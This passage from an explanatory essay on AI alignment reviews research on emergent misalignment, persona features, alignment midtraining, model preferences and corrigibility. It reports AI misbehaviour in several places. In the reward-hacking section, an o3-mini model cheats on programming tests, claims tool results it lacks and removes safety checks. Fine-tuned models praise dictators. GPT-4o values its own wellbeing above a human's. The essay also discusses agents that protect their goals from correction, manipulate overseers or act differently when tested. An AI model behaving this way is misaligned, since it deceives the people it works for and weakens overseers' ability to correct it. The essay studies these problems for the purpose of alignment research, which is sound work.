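| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

All four models then had the same further training, first on example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers. When the researchers also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read about well-behaved AIs still chose the misaligned action less often, 9% of the time compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model that had read about badly behaved AIs started out worse than the one trained on ordinary text, but after this training it chose misaligned actions less often. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour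 may make that behaviour easier for later training to target.

Before the further training, documents about well-behaved AIs had a larger effect when they appeared only near the end of pretraining than when they appeared throughout. After the further training, a model trained on such documents throughout pretraining chose misaligned actions 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for a model trained on about a tenth as many, all in a short final stage. Recent documents seem to have more influence than early ones, which is a reason to doubt that aligned behaviour learned early in pretraining would last through much longer training.

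Tice and colleagues acknowledge that choosing between two written options is a simple test and that their models were too weak for realistic tasks. They could do only one run of each kind, and they didn't use reinforcement learning on reasoning problems.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported an experiment on three versions of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. Two versions went through midtraining, a stage between pretraining and the later rounds. One trained on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AIs, about 340 million tokens (words or pieces of words), and the other trained on the same number about badly behaved AIs. The third version skipped this stage. All three then learned to reason through example solutions and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and similar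 questions. The researchers left out safety training so that it wouldn't hide the effect of the documents.

The effect depended on how closely the test resembled the documents:

| Kind of test | Result after reasoning training |
|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues' multiple-choice questions | Good documents best, no documents next, bad documents worst, with smaller gaps than in the original study |
| Seven tests of chat behaviour | The versions with good and bad documents were similar on five, and each did better on one of the other two |
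| Tasks in which the model acts as an agent | No significant difference on average |

The original finding recurred on the same kind of test but didn't extend to more realistic ones. On the chat tests, both versions trained on the documents did at least as well as the version trained without them. OpenAI suggests that training on documents about alignment may make the topic more prominent to the model, however the AIs in them behave.

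Scores on every chat test except one about blackmail also rose during the reinforcement learning, even though this training rewarded only correct answers to technical problems. In this experiment, training for capability mostly improved aligned behaviour. This isn't strong evidence against Soares, because he expected systems to improve on alignment tests before the sharp left turn. A more capable model may also be better at recognising when it is being tested, and OpenAI says its experiment didn't control for this.

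A better start might have lasted. OpenAI used only one kind of document, inserted it at only one stage, and says 340 million tokens may have been too few. This head start had mostly faded by the time researchers tested realistic behaviour. But all three versions came from the same pretrained model and had the same reasoning training, so the results don't show that every model ends up with the same goals regardless of its early training.

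### When later data favour another goal

The simple loss predicts that a small amount of data that distinguishes between two goals can override a much larger head start. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested nearly the same thing in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, using models with up to 110 billion weights. They invented a job in which an AI clerk assigns trading crews to voyages. They trained some models on documents about clerks who follow a charter of fairness rules that never mentions cost, and others on documents about clerks who always choose the cheapest crew.

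The researchers then trained the models on 8,192 examples of assignments. In the first condition, both motives led to the same choice in every example, so ε was zero. In the second, the researchers replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured the motive opposed to the documents. After training, they tested the models on cases where the motives conflicted. The table gives results for the largest model, which had been trained on 190 million tokens of documents.

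| Motive in the documents | Assignment examples | Choices that followed the documents |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | Both motives agree | 90% |
| Charter | 2% favour the cheapest crew | 13% |
| Cheapest crew | Both motives agree | 92% |
| Cheapest crew | 2% favour the charter | 46% |

When the examples didn't distinguish between the motives, early training largely determined which one the model followed, so the result was strongly path dependent. A few clear examples removed most of that dependence. Langosco and colleagues found something similar in CoinRun, where moving the coin in 2% of levels greatly reduced the agents' habit of running past it. This sensitivity helps developers if the clear examples favour the intended goal, but rater mistakes on 2% of examples could undo the effect of good early training.

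Examples that favoured low cost changed the models more than examples that favoured the charter did, perhaps because pretraining text already describes many people trying to save money.

A model's statements about its motives also predicted its choices poorly. The charter-trained model that had switched to choosing cheap crews could still recall the charter, and in conversation it endorsed the rules about as often as the model that followed them. Baines and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a smaller model with reinforcement learning instead of worked examples. Without written reasoning, the charter documents raised its rate of following the charter by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 after training on examples. When it reasoned in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter and then chose the cheaper crew.

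Baines and colleagues ran most conditions only once, in an invented setting, and they expect AI companies to have better methods than the public ones they used. They also cite a more positive result from Anthropic. Kutasov and colleagues found that training a model on documents about a constitution, a written statement of how a model should behave, improved its behaviour on agentic tests outside the training examples. That improvement could persist through later reinforcement learning. The two studies used different documents, models and later training, so it isn't yet clear which of these makes good initial behaviour last.

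## When narrow training changes a model's whole character

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of bad examples can cause broadly harmful behaviour, which researchers now call emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security hole. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, sometimes praising dictators or recommending crimes. If a system's goals were a free parameter, this training should have left them unchanged, because its topic was unrelated to goals.

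The size of the effect depends on the questions asked. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports that Betley and colleagues found 20% misaligned answers on eight selected questions and 6% on a wider set of 48.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes two controls that Betley and colleagues also ran. They trained some models on secure code, and others on the same kind of insecure code in conversations that presented it as educational. Neither group became broadly misaligned, so the insecure code alone can't explain the effect. An assistant behaves badly when it hides a security hole from a user who wanted working code, but not when it supplies an example for a security course, and the models seem to have learned from that difference.

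The educational control may be less reliable in smaller models. Nadaf repeated it on a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, which gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time after training on insecure code and 4.5 to 8.0% of the time after training on the educational version. As expected, the first training step pushed the model harder towards misaligned answers when the code was not educational, but this difference was only about 7% as large as the push that the two datasets had in common.

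### Why the model learns the general lesson

A model could fit the training data by learning to write insecure code and changing nothing else. In *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) asked why it doesn't. They obtained a narrow solution by adding a KL-divergence penalty for changing the model's answers outside the training topic. Compared with this narrow solution, the general solution achieved lower training loss for a change in the weights of a given size, withstood perturbation better, and had more effect on predictions on pretraining text.

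A small calculation shows how the first two results could arise. Suppose a model trains on bad medical advice. Let u be the change in a trait that affects all its answers, such as carelessness about harm, and let v be a change that affects only medical answers. Its tendency to give bad answers is then

medical questions: a·u + v

other questions: a·u

where a measures how strongly the general trait affects answers. If training stops when the medical tendency reaches s, every pair with a·u + v = s has the same loss, including the purely narrow solution u = 0, v = s. The data don't favour any of them. But gradient flow from u = v = 0 always moves in the direction (a, 1), so it ends at

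u = s·a/(a² + 1), v = s/(a² + 1)

| a | Bad tendency on other questions, as a share of s | Size of the weight change, compared with the narrow solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 89% |
| 1 | 50% | 71% |
| 3 | 90% | 32% |

With a = 3, nearly all of the bad tendency spreads to other topics, and the weights move less than a third as far as they would for the narrow solution. Noise proportional to the size of the weight change would also disturb the narrow solution about three times as much. So a model can become broadly misaligned even though the loss rewards misbehaviour only in medical answers, because inductive bias determines how far the change spreads.

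This comparison comes closest to directly measuring two dispositions in the same loss landscape, but both dispositions are bad. It shows that broad misalignment is easier to learn from bad examples than narrow misalignment. It doesn't show that misalignment is easier to learn than alignment. By the same reasoning, good examples would spread good behaviour beyond their topic.

Training very few numbers can be enough to produce the broad change. Turner and colleagues did it by adding the product of a single column and a single row of numbers to one of a model's weight matrices. For a matrix with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, that means training 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million. In other experiments, a model with 14 billion weights gave misaligned answers 40% of the time and coherent answers 99% of the time, so the misaligned answers weren't a sign that fine-tuning had simply damaged it.

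### Does another route lead somewhere better?

Ordinary training might reach the narrow solution if it took a different path. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tested this by fine-tuning a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice. They varied the learning rate schedule, lowering the rate smoothly in some runs, restarting it in others, and raising and lowering it in cycles in the rest. They then looked for a pair of runs in which the one with lower training loss also gave better-aligned answers on other topics.

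With only 24 test questions, they found gaps of up to 16 points on a 100-point scale of alignment. The gaps shrank as they added questions, which suggests that they were mostly chance:

| Test questions | Largest gap with 24 questions | Largest gap with the most questions |
|---|---|---|
| General questions from users | 9.9 points | 4.1 points (200 questions) |
| Questions from a harmfulness benchmark | 14.4 points | 1.5 points (320 questions) |

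In these runs, models that fitted the bad advice more closely were generally less aligned elsewhere. On the 320 questions, the correlation between training loss and alignment score was 0.84. The same pattern appeared for most of the other models and datasets tested, although in some cases the loss levelled off early.

Broad misalignment therefore looks like an attractor, in the flow sense, for this training set-up. Zhang and colleagues note that the runs may all have ended in one minimum of the loss landscape, or in several that all produce misalignment. The runs also started from the same model, trained only a small set of added weights, and used one dataset in the schedule test. Changing the starting point might matter more than changing the schedule.

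Nadaf looked at the shape of the landscape more directly and found no evidence that the loss is flat in the directions that change a model's character. Such flatness is one possible explanation of emergent misalignment, because it would let the model's character drift without raising the loss. If moving the weights a distance t from the minimum raises the loss in proportion to t^k, an ordinary bowl has k = 2 and a flatter valley has a larger k, which would lower the local learning coefficient. Nadaf estimated k at 2.001 for the directions associated with misaligned characters and 2.002 for random ones. The method gave 4.00 on an artificial valley with k = 4, so it would probably have detected a flat direction.

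The loss was about seven times as curved along the character directions as along the random ones. We would expect this if small changes in those directions have large effects on behaviour, and it fits the finding that the general solution needs only a small change in the weights. It is also evidence against the idea that nothing in the network depends on the model's character. However, the measurements come from one model, and Nadaf didn't compare the curvature around a good character with the curvature around a bad one.

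### Characters inside the model

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI suggested what the general trait might be. They first showed that the effect isn't specific to code by training GPT-4o on incorrect advice in eight areas, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. Every set of incorrect advice made the model broadly misaligned, while the matching sets of correct advice did not. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than absurdly wrong advice.

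Reinforcement learning produced the effect too. When Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini for inaccurate answers in one area, it became misaligned in others. A reward is a single number and carries much less information than a written example of bad advice, so they suggest that the training drew on something already in the model. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes described itself as having a "bad boy" persona.

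Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find out what had changed inside GPT-4o. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks down a model's internal activity into a few active features from a very long list. They trained it on activity from GPT-4o as it read pretraining text, then looked for features that became more active after fine-tuning on bad advice. One of these, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Artificially increasing it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and decreasing it made the misaligned models behave better. Several of the other features that controlled misalignment were related to sarcasm.

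Their explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, because the text contains many kinds of writer and speaker. Some of these characters would give bad medical advice. Strengthening one of them lowers the loss by making the bad advice in the training data more probable, but it also changes what the model says about crime and dictators, because the character has opinions about those too. This character is the general trait u in the calculation above.

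Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced such features to their likely source by searching a million web documents for text that activated them. They kept finding stories about villains, domination and harmful agents. Strengthening individual features made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and adjusting the features in misaligned models brought the rate nearly back to normal.

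Nadaf found that the structure exists before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf had the Qwen model read the same answers after telling it that the speaker was either reckless or careful, and recorded how its internal activity differed. The differences were similar for answers about four unrelated subjects, including code. When Nadaf removed the corresponding directions from the model's activity throughout training on bad advice, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had no such effect. But the model also failed to learn the bad advice, so the intervention didn't produce a narrow solution.

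### One character or many partial changes?

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute that fine-tuning switches the model to an evil character. They measured how far each test question was from the fine-tuning questions in the original model's internal representation. After fine-tuning, closer questions drew more harmful answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models that were only told to act evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind. If fine-tuning replaced one character with another, distance from the training data shouldn't matter so much.

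They also changed the format of the training examples without changing the content, for instance by rewriting bad medical advice as computer functions that returned the same advice. These changes cut the rate of misaligned answers by about half on average. The internal direction that distinguished misaligned answers in a model trained on medical advice was almost unrelated to the one in a model trained on insecure code. Removing the medical model's own direction lowered its misalignment from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the code model's direction from it raised its misalignment to 15.3%.

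So it would be too simple to speak of a single evil attractor that every bad dataset leads to. But a general trait doesn't have to affect all questions equally. If it affects a certain question with strength b instead of a, the calculation above gives a bad tendency of

s·a·b/(a² + 1)

on that question, which rises with b. Questions that resemble the training data probably have a larger b. Training could then strengthen a real character and still change some answers much more than others. Li and colleagues' results on direction suggest that there are several such characters, or several parts of one, and that the data determine which of them training strengthens.

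On both accounts, narrow training data changed behaviour that looks like an expression of values, and changed it in a predictable direction. This matters for Soares's premise because it means goals are not a free parameter in the sense of being unaffected by training on other things. They could still be free in a weaker sense, if developers can get equally capable models with quite different characters by choosing different data.

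### How strong is the pull back?

If bad examples strengthen a bad character, good examples should strengthen a good one, and Wang and colleagues found that they do. They had misaligned GPT-4o by training it on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and they then trained it on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. When they used correct health advice instead, the same number of steps brought the rate to 0.5%, even though the insecure code had nothing to do with health.

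This is some of the best evidence that models have a good character that is easy to reach, since a few examples on one subject improved behaviour on all the others. But some kinds of bad behaviour had not returned to their original level after 180 steps, and the model trained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code.

Comparing 6,000 bad examples with fewer than 200 good ones would exaggerate the difference in strength, because a model may become misaligned well before it has seen all 6,000. Wang and colleagues' other experiments, which mixed correct and incorrect answers, are more informative. The model became mildly misaligned when a quarter of the health answers were subtly wrong. With code, this happened only when 75% of the answers were insecure. If a good character had a much stronger pull than its rivals, it should have survived the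 health mixture, since three quarters of those answers were correct.

Some of the recovery may also be due to incidental features of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. The model seemed to recover after just 40 safe examples, and it stayed aligned even when they trained it on risky advice again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and they could misalign the model a second time. This fits Huang and colleagues' finding that models quickly lose either kind of recently learned behaviour.

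Even good answers don't always help. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on chemistry questions from a public website, paired with either the highest-rated or the lowest-rated answer. Both sets caused some broad misalignment, though the low-rated answers caused more. GPT-4o itself wrote the correct advice that Wang and colleagues used, so the advice probably resembled the model's usual answers. It isn't clear how much good examples improve behaviour through their content and how much through their similarity to what the model already does.

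### Preferences that become more alike

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) examined the preferences that models already have, whereas emergent misalignment concerns changes in character after fine-tuning. The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They then asked 23 models to choose the event they preferred from many different pairs, answering "A" or "B". They also swapped the order of the options and averaged the results.

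They fitted each event x with an average utility μ_x and a variance σ_x², so that the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ is again the standard normal probability. If a model's choices are inconsistent, no set of utilities will predict them well. The fit improved steadily with the size of the model. Larger models also had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Choices made by tossing a coin would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, and in the largest models the rate was below 1%. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, these models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

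Coherence and general capability therefore increased together. Mazeika and colleagues also found that more capable models had more similar utilities, even across model families, which looks like an attractor in the convergence sense. The researchers suspect that overlapping pretraining data is the cause.

The models' values were not what developers would have chosen. By one calculation, GPT-4o valued one life in Japan about as much as ten in the United States, and it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. More reassuringly, larger models were less inclined to favour coercive forms of power. If models' values do converge, they seem to converge on a mixture of good and bad, which would mean that training pulls them towards values other than the ones developers intended.

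The method may not measure values, for several reasons. The models could not rate two events as equally good. A small model that tends to pick whichever option comes first will look indifferent once the researchers average over both orders, so coherence may grow partly because larger models handle the question format better. A model that has learned how people usually rank events could also produce a consistent ranking without having any aims of its own. The open questions don't rule this out, because the models answer those only in words too, and Baines and colleagues' models endorsed one set of rules in conversation while choosing by another.

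Less noise could also produce the apparent convergence. Suppose that all models have the same underlying utilities, but each measurement adds independent noise with r times the variance of those utilities. The expected similarity between two models is then roughly

1/(1 + r)

This is 0.5 when r = 1 and 0.91 when r = 0.1. So if larger models only answered more consistently, they would appear to converge even though the underlying preferences were the same at every size. We would still need some common source to explain why the models shared those preferences.

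### Would a more capable system keep its character?

One can read these results as good news about alignment. On this reading, pretraining gives a model several broad characters, at least one of which is decent, and a modest amount of good data selects it. Developers would then be choosing from a fairly short list, rather than from the countless alternative goals that the counting argument assumes. A mistake in one area would also tend to show up in many others, where developers could notice it.

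On the less optimistic reading, these characters imitate people and fictional villains, and are only as reliable as the imitation. The evidence that they come from text is fairly good. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) adds an experiment with artificial tasks in which the researchers controlled the pretraining data. When a task was hard to learn, misbehaviour spread further across subjects if the model had seen more of it in pretraining. The amount made little difference for an easy task, so pretraining may not explain every case.

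These two readings agree about current models but disagree about what happens when developers train a system for a long time on tasks that no human character in the text could do, or on which a decent character would score worse. A character is useful in fine-tuning because it makes the examples more probable. That explanation doesn't imply that the character will remain useful once reward depends on results. In OpenAI's realistic tests, the head start from training on text about well-behaved AIs had mostly faded after reasoning training.

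Wang and colleagues' experiments with reward hacking, in which a model gets its reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, hint at what might replace it. One model in the o3-mini family learned during reinforcement learning to cheat on programming tests in about 80% of cases. It scored zero on their main test of misalignment, which looks for malicious or criminal answers. But it was more likely than a model trained with a stricter grader to claim results from tools it didn't have, and to remove safety checks when they got in the way of its task. Soares's argument predicts this sort of behaviour, and a developer who checked only for malicious or criminal answers would have missed it.

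## Can a capable system correct its own goals?

In the experiments so far, developers chose the data and the loss. A system that can do research could also look for faults in itself and change its own beliefs or habits. In the self-revision sense, an attractor is where that process ends.

Suppose most of the logarithms in a model's training problems happened to start with the digit 2, and the model learned to guess 2 as the first digit. Later, it guesses wrong while designing a suspension bridge, and the bridge fails in a simulated storm. The model looks for the mistake, finds the faulty logarithm and recalculates it without guessing. It doesn't need a trainer to do this, and almost any goal it might have would give it a reason to make the bridge stand.

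Suppose also that raters rewarded flattery along with kindness, and the model came to value both being kind and making people dependent on it. It may notice the second desire, but no simulation fails because of it. The model might give up that desire, give up kindness, or merge the two into a new trait, depending on what it already values.

### Judging a new goal by the old one

This contrast has a hidden premise, which is that a system judges any change to itself by the goals it has now. Write U(a) for the value that its present goal gives to plan a, and a_U for the plan that scores highest. For any other goal V, with best plan a_V,

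U(a_U) ≥ U(a_V)

because a_U is by definition the best plan according to U. Adopting V would lead the system to carry out a_V, so by its present standard the change can't be an improvement. For example, say plan A gives people 10 units of help and no dependence, while plan B gives them 9 units of help and 3 of dependence. A model that values a unit of dependence half as much as a unit of help scores the plans 10 and 10.5, and chooses B. If it stopped valuing dependence it would choose A, which is worse by its present standard.

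Beliefs are different. If the system can make an observation x at no cost, then

average over x of max_a E[U(a) | x] ≥ max_a E[U(a)]

because the system can always ignore what it sees. This holds for every U, so systems with opposite goals all have reason to improve their beliefs, while each has reason to keep its own goal.

Designers may even want the premise to hold. Byrnes (2026) explains in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* that a system that tries to maximise the output of its utility function, the rule that scores outcomes, can succeed by editing that function. If the system judges plans by its current function, a plan to edit the function usually scores badly. But this safeguard would also protect a mistaken goal.

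The premise can fail if a system has preferences about its own preferences. Byrnes's 2025 review gives the example of people who take drugs to reduce their appetite or improve their attention because they dislike their own drives.

The contrast also makes beliefs look easier to correct than they often are. Byrnes points out that fields such as moral philosophy and military strategy have few decisive tests. Mathematicians built their subject by judging whether ideas made sense together, without proof-checking software, and their judgement improved with practice. A mind can therefore improve its standards without an outside check, at least where there is a right answer.

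### An agent that wants its mistakes fixed

Paul Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017) describes a kind of agent that would welcome correction of its goals. He uses "corrigible" broadly, for an agent that keeps its overseer informed and in control and helps find and fix errors in its own design. His "act-based" agent does what its overseer would prefer in the short term. If the overseer presses the off button, the agent switches off because the overseer wants it to. Most agents have reason to protect their goals from change, but this agent follows its overseer's preferences about whether to do so.

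Such an agent may have a distorted idea of what the overseer wants, but it can predict that the overseer would want the distortion removed. It will therefore help to remove it and will try to build successors with less of it. Christiano concludes that corrigibility has a "broad basin of attraction", meaning that a range of imperfect agents would improve over time. He compares developing these agents to walking along the bottom of a ravine instead of on a balance beam.

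This is compatible with the premise about current goals. The agent still judges changes by its current goal, but that goal refers to another person's wishes, so the agent counts a more accurate idea of those wishes as an improvement.

The argument doesn't work for an agent that is corrigible only as a means to something else. Suppose an agent has its own copy of the overseer's long-term values and accepts correction because it expects the overseer to promote them. Christiano notes that a slight difference between the copy and the original would make the two adversaries. *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022) questions his contrast between corrigibility and learning values directly, because an agent that knew it was unsure about human values, and investigated them much as people do, might also remove its mistakes faster than it made new ones.

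Christiano called his argument "not at all formal". He acknowledged that some small changes to a mind would still make it stop being corrigible, and that corrigibility learned through training could fail in unfamiliar situations.

### How near is near enough?

A simple model can make the claim more precise. Let e be the share of an agent's choices that depart from what its overseer wants. In each round of revision, the agent and overseer repair some of these departures, while the agent's learning adds new ones, δ. Assume that an agent with more departures is less willing to reveal them, so that the amount repaired is k·e(1 − e), where k measures how good the agent and overseer are at finding and fixing faults. Then

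e_new = e − k·e(1 − e) + δ

Repairs and new errors balance at

e = ½(1 ± √(1 − 4δ/k))

The lower value is where the agent settles, and the upper value is the edge of the basin. With δ = 0.045:

| k | Agent settles at | Edge of the basin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 18% | 82% |
| 0.2 | 34% | 66% |
| Below 0.18 | Nowhere | No basin |

In this model, an agent is "near enough" if it starts below the basin's edge, which exists only if δ is less than k/4. Even inside the basin, the agent doesn't reach zero error. Nobody has measured k or δ for a real system, so the table shows what the claim requires, but not whether any system meets that requirement.

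The model also treats all errors alike, but errors that interfere with correction matter more than others. Engineers can reprogram a distant space probe by radio, but a single faulty update that stops it receiving signals ends their control for good. Similarly, an agent that misjudges its overseer's taste in prose is easier to repair than one that misjudges what counts as misleading the overseer. Christiano thinks agents will find it fairly easy to judge what is misleading, since predicting whether a plan would mislead someone is easier than devising a good deception.

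Another objection is that a mind can drift in many ways, and a basin has to correct all of them. If there were 1,000 independent kinds of drift, each with a 99% chance of being corrected, the chance that all of them were corrected would be about 0.004%. But the kinds of drift are unlikely to be independent, and training or self-modification may move a system in only a few of the possible directions.

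### When the tests stop finding faults

Jeremy Gillen mainly objects, in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025), that repair will stop too soon. He imagines a builder who can test a new cargo ship only on a lake but must promise that it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Lake tests will reveal the leaks, but once those are fixed, further tests will reveal nothing, so the builder will need a theory of waves and rust.

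For an AI, the ocean corresponds to the situation after it has run perhaps ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about why it does what it does. Developers can train away every fault they see before then, but they may only be teaching the system to pass their tests. A system that is willing to help correct its goals may not be able to help much, since it also has to guess how it will change. For example, a system that consults an imagined overseer only when it thinks the overseer knows more will stop once it knows more itself. In the model above, k falls as developers run out of visible faults to correct, so the basin can disappear just when the test results look best.

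Commenters asked why there couldn't be a middle ground, where the system reports a problem as it starts to run into it. Gillen agreed that some changes would be gradual enough for this, but expected that a system would usually stop endorsing a habit all at once. One commenter replied that people often lose their religious faith in stages, with suspicions along the way. Gillen accepted the comparison and likened developers to a pastor who tries to redirect the process and sometimes succeeds.

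Another commenter asked why the system wouldn't turn out to be corrigible underneath. Gillen described his case as an underspecification argument and a generalisation of Carlsmith's counting argument. It therefore shares that argument's weakness of depending on how likely training is to produce each hidden flaw. Gillen considers the iterative approach "near guaranteed to fail", but he bases this on his own search through possible flaws, and he warns that such a search can overestimate the risk.

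Byrnes's 2026 post partly defends Christiano against a different worry, that an agent seeking approval would manipulate whoever gives it. In his example, Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex could win Hugh's approval by tricking him into thinking he is honest. But when Alex considers this plan, he imagines how Hugh would react to it now, and he pictures Hugh appalled. An AI might likewise judge its plans by whether its overseer would approve of them now, before any manipulation.

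Byrnes discusses two problems with this. The AI would need a learned stand-in for the overseer, which could differ from the real person, and the stand-in couldn't judge plans involving science that the overseer doesn't understand. He doesn't know whether these problems can be solved. Gillen's example of the imagined overseer shows how the first problem could get worse as the system learns.

Max Harms has proposed making corrigibility an AI's only goal, so that no other goal gives it a reason to resist correction. Harms worries that oversight might still fail with a superintelligence, because people might be no more able to check its plans than a preschooler is to check an adult's. *Corrigibility scales to value alignment* (2026) argues instead that a corrigible AI would develop fairly naturally into a superintelligence whose values roughly match its overseer's. There is almost no experimental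 evidence to settle this, and Harms said in an interview with Robert Wiblin that essentially no empirical work, such as benchmarks or training runs, had followed the proposal.

### Bargaining between a model's own values

The commenter under Soares's post who proposed a "meta ethics" attractor expects it to be stronger than the capabilities attractor. The commenter thinks corrigibility generalises very badly, ordinary values generalise tolerably, and ways of weighing values against each other generalise very well.

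The reasoning relies on bargaining between parts of a network that have acquired different values. The commenter regards these parts as overlapping agents because there is no single correct way to draw the boundary of "the agent". They bargain by weighing values, deciding when each applies, and looking for cases where a proposed policy would violate one. Moral philosophers do much the same when they test a theory with counterexamples.

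The commenter adds that evolution probably didn't select for this kind of reasoning, because few people do it even now. If so, people who do it may be following a pattern that many other learners would also discover. The commenter admits this seems like a stretch.

Even if the argument is right, it shows that minds share a procedure, which needn't lead them to the same values. Suppose two models both score each option by how well it serves their values, weighted by the strength of each value. One gives honesty a weight of 0.7 and pleasing people 0.3, and the other has these weights reversed. The first would tell a customer an unwelcome truth, and the second wouldn't. For their values to converge, reflection would also have to bring the weights closer together, and the comment gives little reason to expect that.

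### How much the system learns between checks

In a 2025 review, Byrnes argues that people disagree over whether capabilities or alignment generalises further partly because they make different assumptions about supervision. Optimists point out that people have preferences about things they don't know how to do. Someone with no idea how to make a plague can still oppose making one, and an AI that understands this can ask when it is unsure. This works best if people see each new discovery and can say what they think of it. Pessimists imagine a system that makes one discovery after another alone, until it has options and concepts that nobody has given it feedback on.

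To illustrate the pessimistic case, Byrnes invents a demigod called Ev who designs humans, tests them in Africa 100,000 years ago, and then leaves them alone until 2025. She gave them a drive to explore, and she returns to find them satisfying it indoors with video games. AI developers can check on their systems much more often than Ev did. In the model above, new errors per check, δ, presumably increase with how much the system learns on its own between checks. With k = 0.5 and δ starting at 0.045, the basin disappears if δ grows to just under three times that value.

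Byrnes doubts that people will remain closely involved. Many hope AI will speed up alignment research tenfold, and he thinks that would require systems that learn without people. He thinks good motives could survive such learning, but would not by default.

A commenter was more hopeful because language models learn about human values in far more detail than Ev provided, and because each generation of models may be only slightly more capable than the last. Byrnes replied that humans went from stone tools to nuclear weapons through their own learning, with basically the same brains they had 100,000 years ago. By that reasoning, gradual improvements in how developers build models wouldn't limit how far a finished model could change.

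### Testing self-revision

Gradient-based theory can't settle whether a capable system can correct its own goals, because it assumes a fixed loss. If a model chooses its own training data, the loss changes whenever the model does. If it edits its own instructions or notes, its behaviour can change while its weights stay the same.

We can still calculate a single step. Suppose a model writes texts, each with probability p(x), keeps each one with probability s(x), and trains on those it kept. The first small step of gradient descent moves the weights in the direction

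∇ log Σ_x p(x)s(x)

with s held fixed, which is towards texts more likely to be kept. If the model keeps everything, the sum is always 1 and the average gradient is zero. Every disposition then stays as it is, apart from random drift, so the direction of change depends on how the model selects texts. A simulation that rejects collapsing bridges pulls all models the same way. If each model relies on its own judgement, it moves towards what it already approves of.

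Suppose each round of training fits the kept texts exactly. The odds of a trait are then multiplied by the ratio between the pass rates of texts with and without it. If half the texts show the trait at first:

| Trait and judge | Ratio of pass rates | Share after 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing 2, judged by a simulation | 1/9 | Almost zero |
| Encouraging dependence, judged by a model that mildly disapproves | 0.8 | 10% |
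| Encouraging dependence, judged by an indifferent model | 1 | 50% |
| Encouraging dependence, judged by a model that mildly approves | 1.2 | 86% |

Researchers could test this by giving each copy of a model one of four kinds of fault: a false belief that makes tasks fail, a false belief that doesn't, an unwanted aim that makes tasks fail, or an unwanted aim that doesn't. They would adjust the faults so that each initially affected about the same share of answers. Each copy would then work on tasks and choose the examples for its next round of fine-tuning. In a second version of the test, each copy would rewrite its standing instructions instead of choosing examples.

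If the faults that cause failures faded and the others persisted, correction would seem to depend on whether a fault meets outside feedback, not on whether it is a belief or an aim. Christiano's argument predicts that copies trained to follow an overseer's wishes would also remove an unwanted aim that causes no failures, if they could recognise that the overseer would object to it. Researchers could look for the edge of the basin by making that aim stronger in some copies than in others. If copies that started with different mixtures of values ended with similar ones, that would support the meta-ethics argument. Researchers could also test Byrnes's point about supervision by varying the number of rounds between human checks.

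A model that recognised the experiment might make whatever edits it thought the researchers wanted. The researchers would therefore need to measure the results on ordinary-looking tasks, where a model that still wanted people to depend on it could act on that desire.
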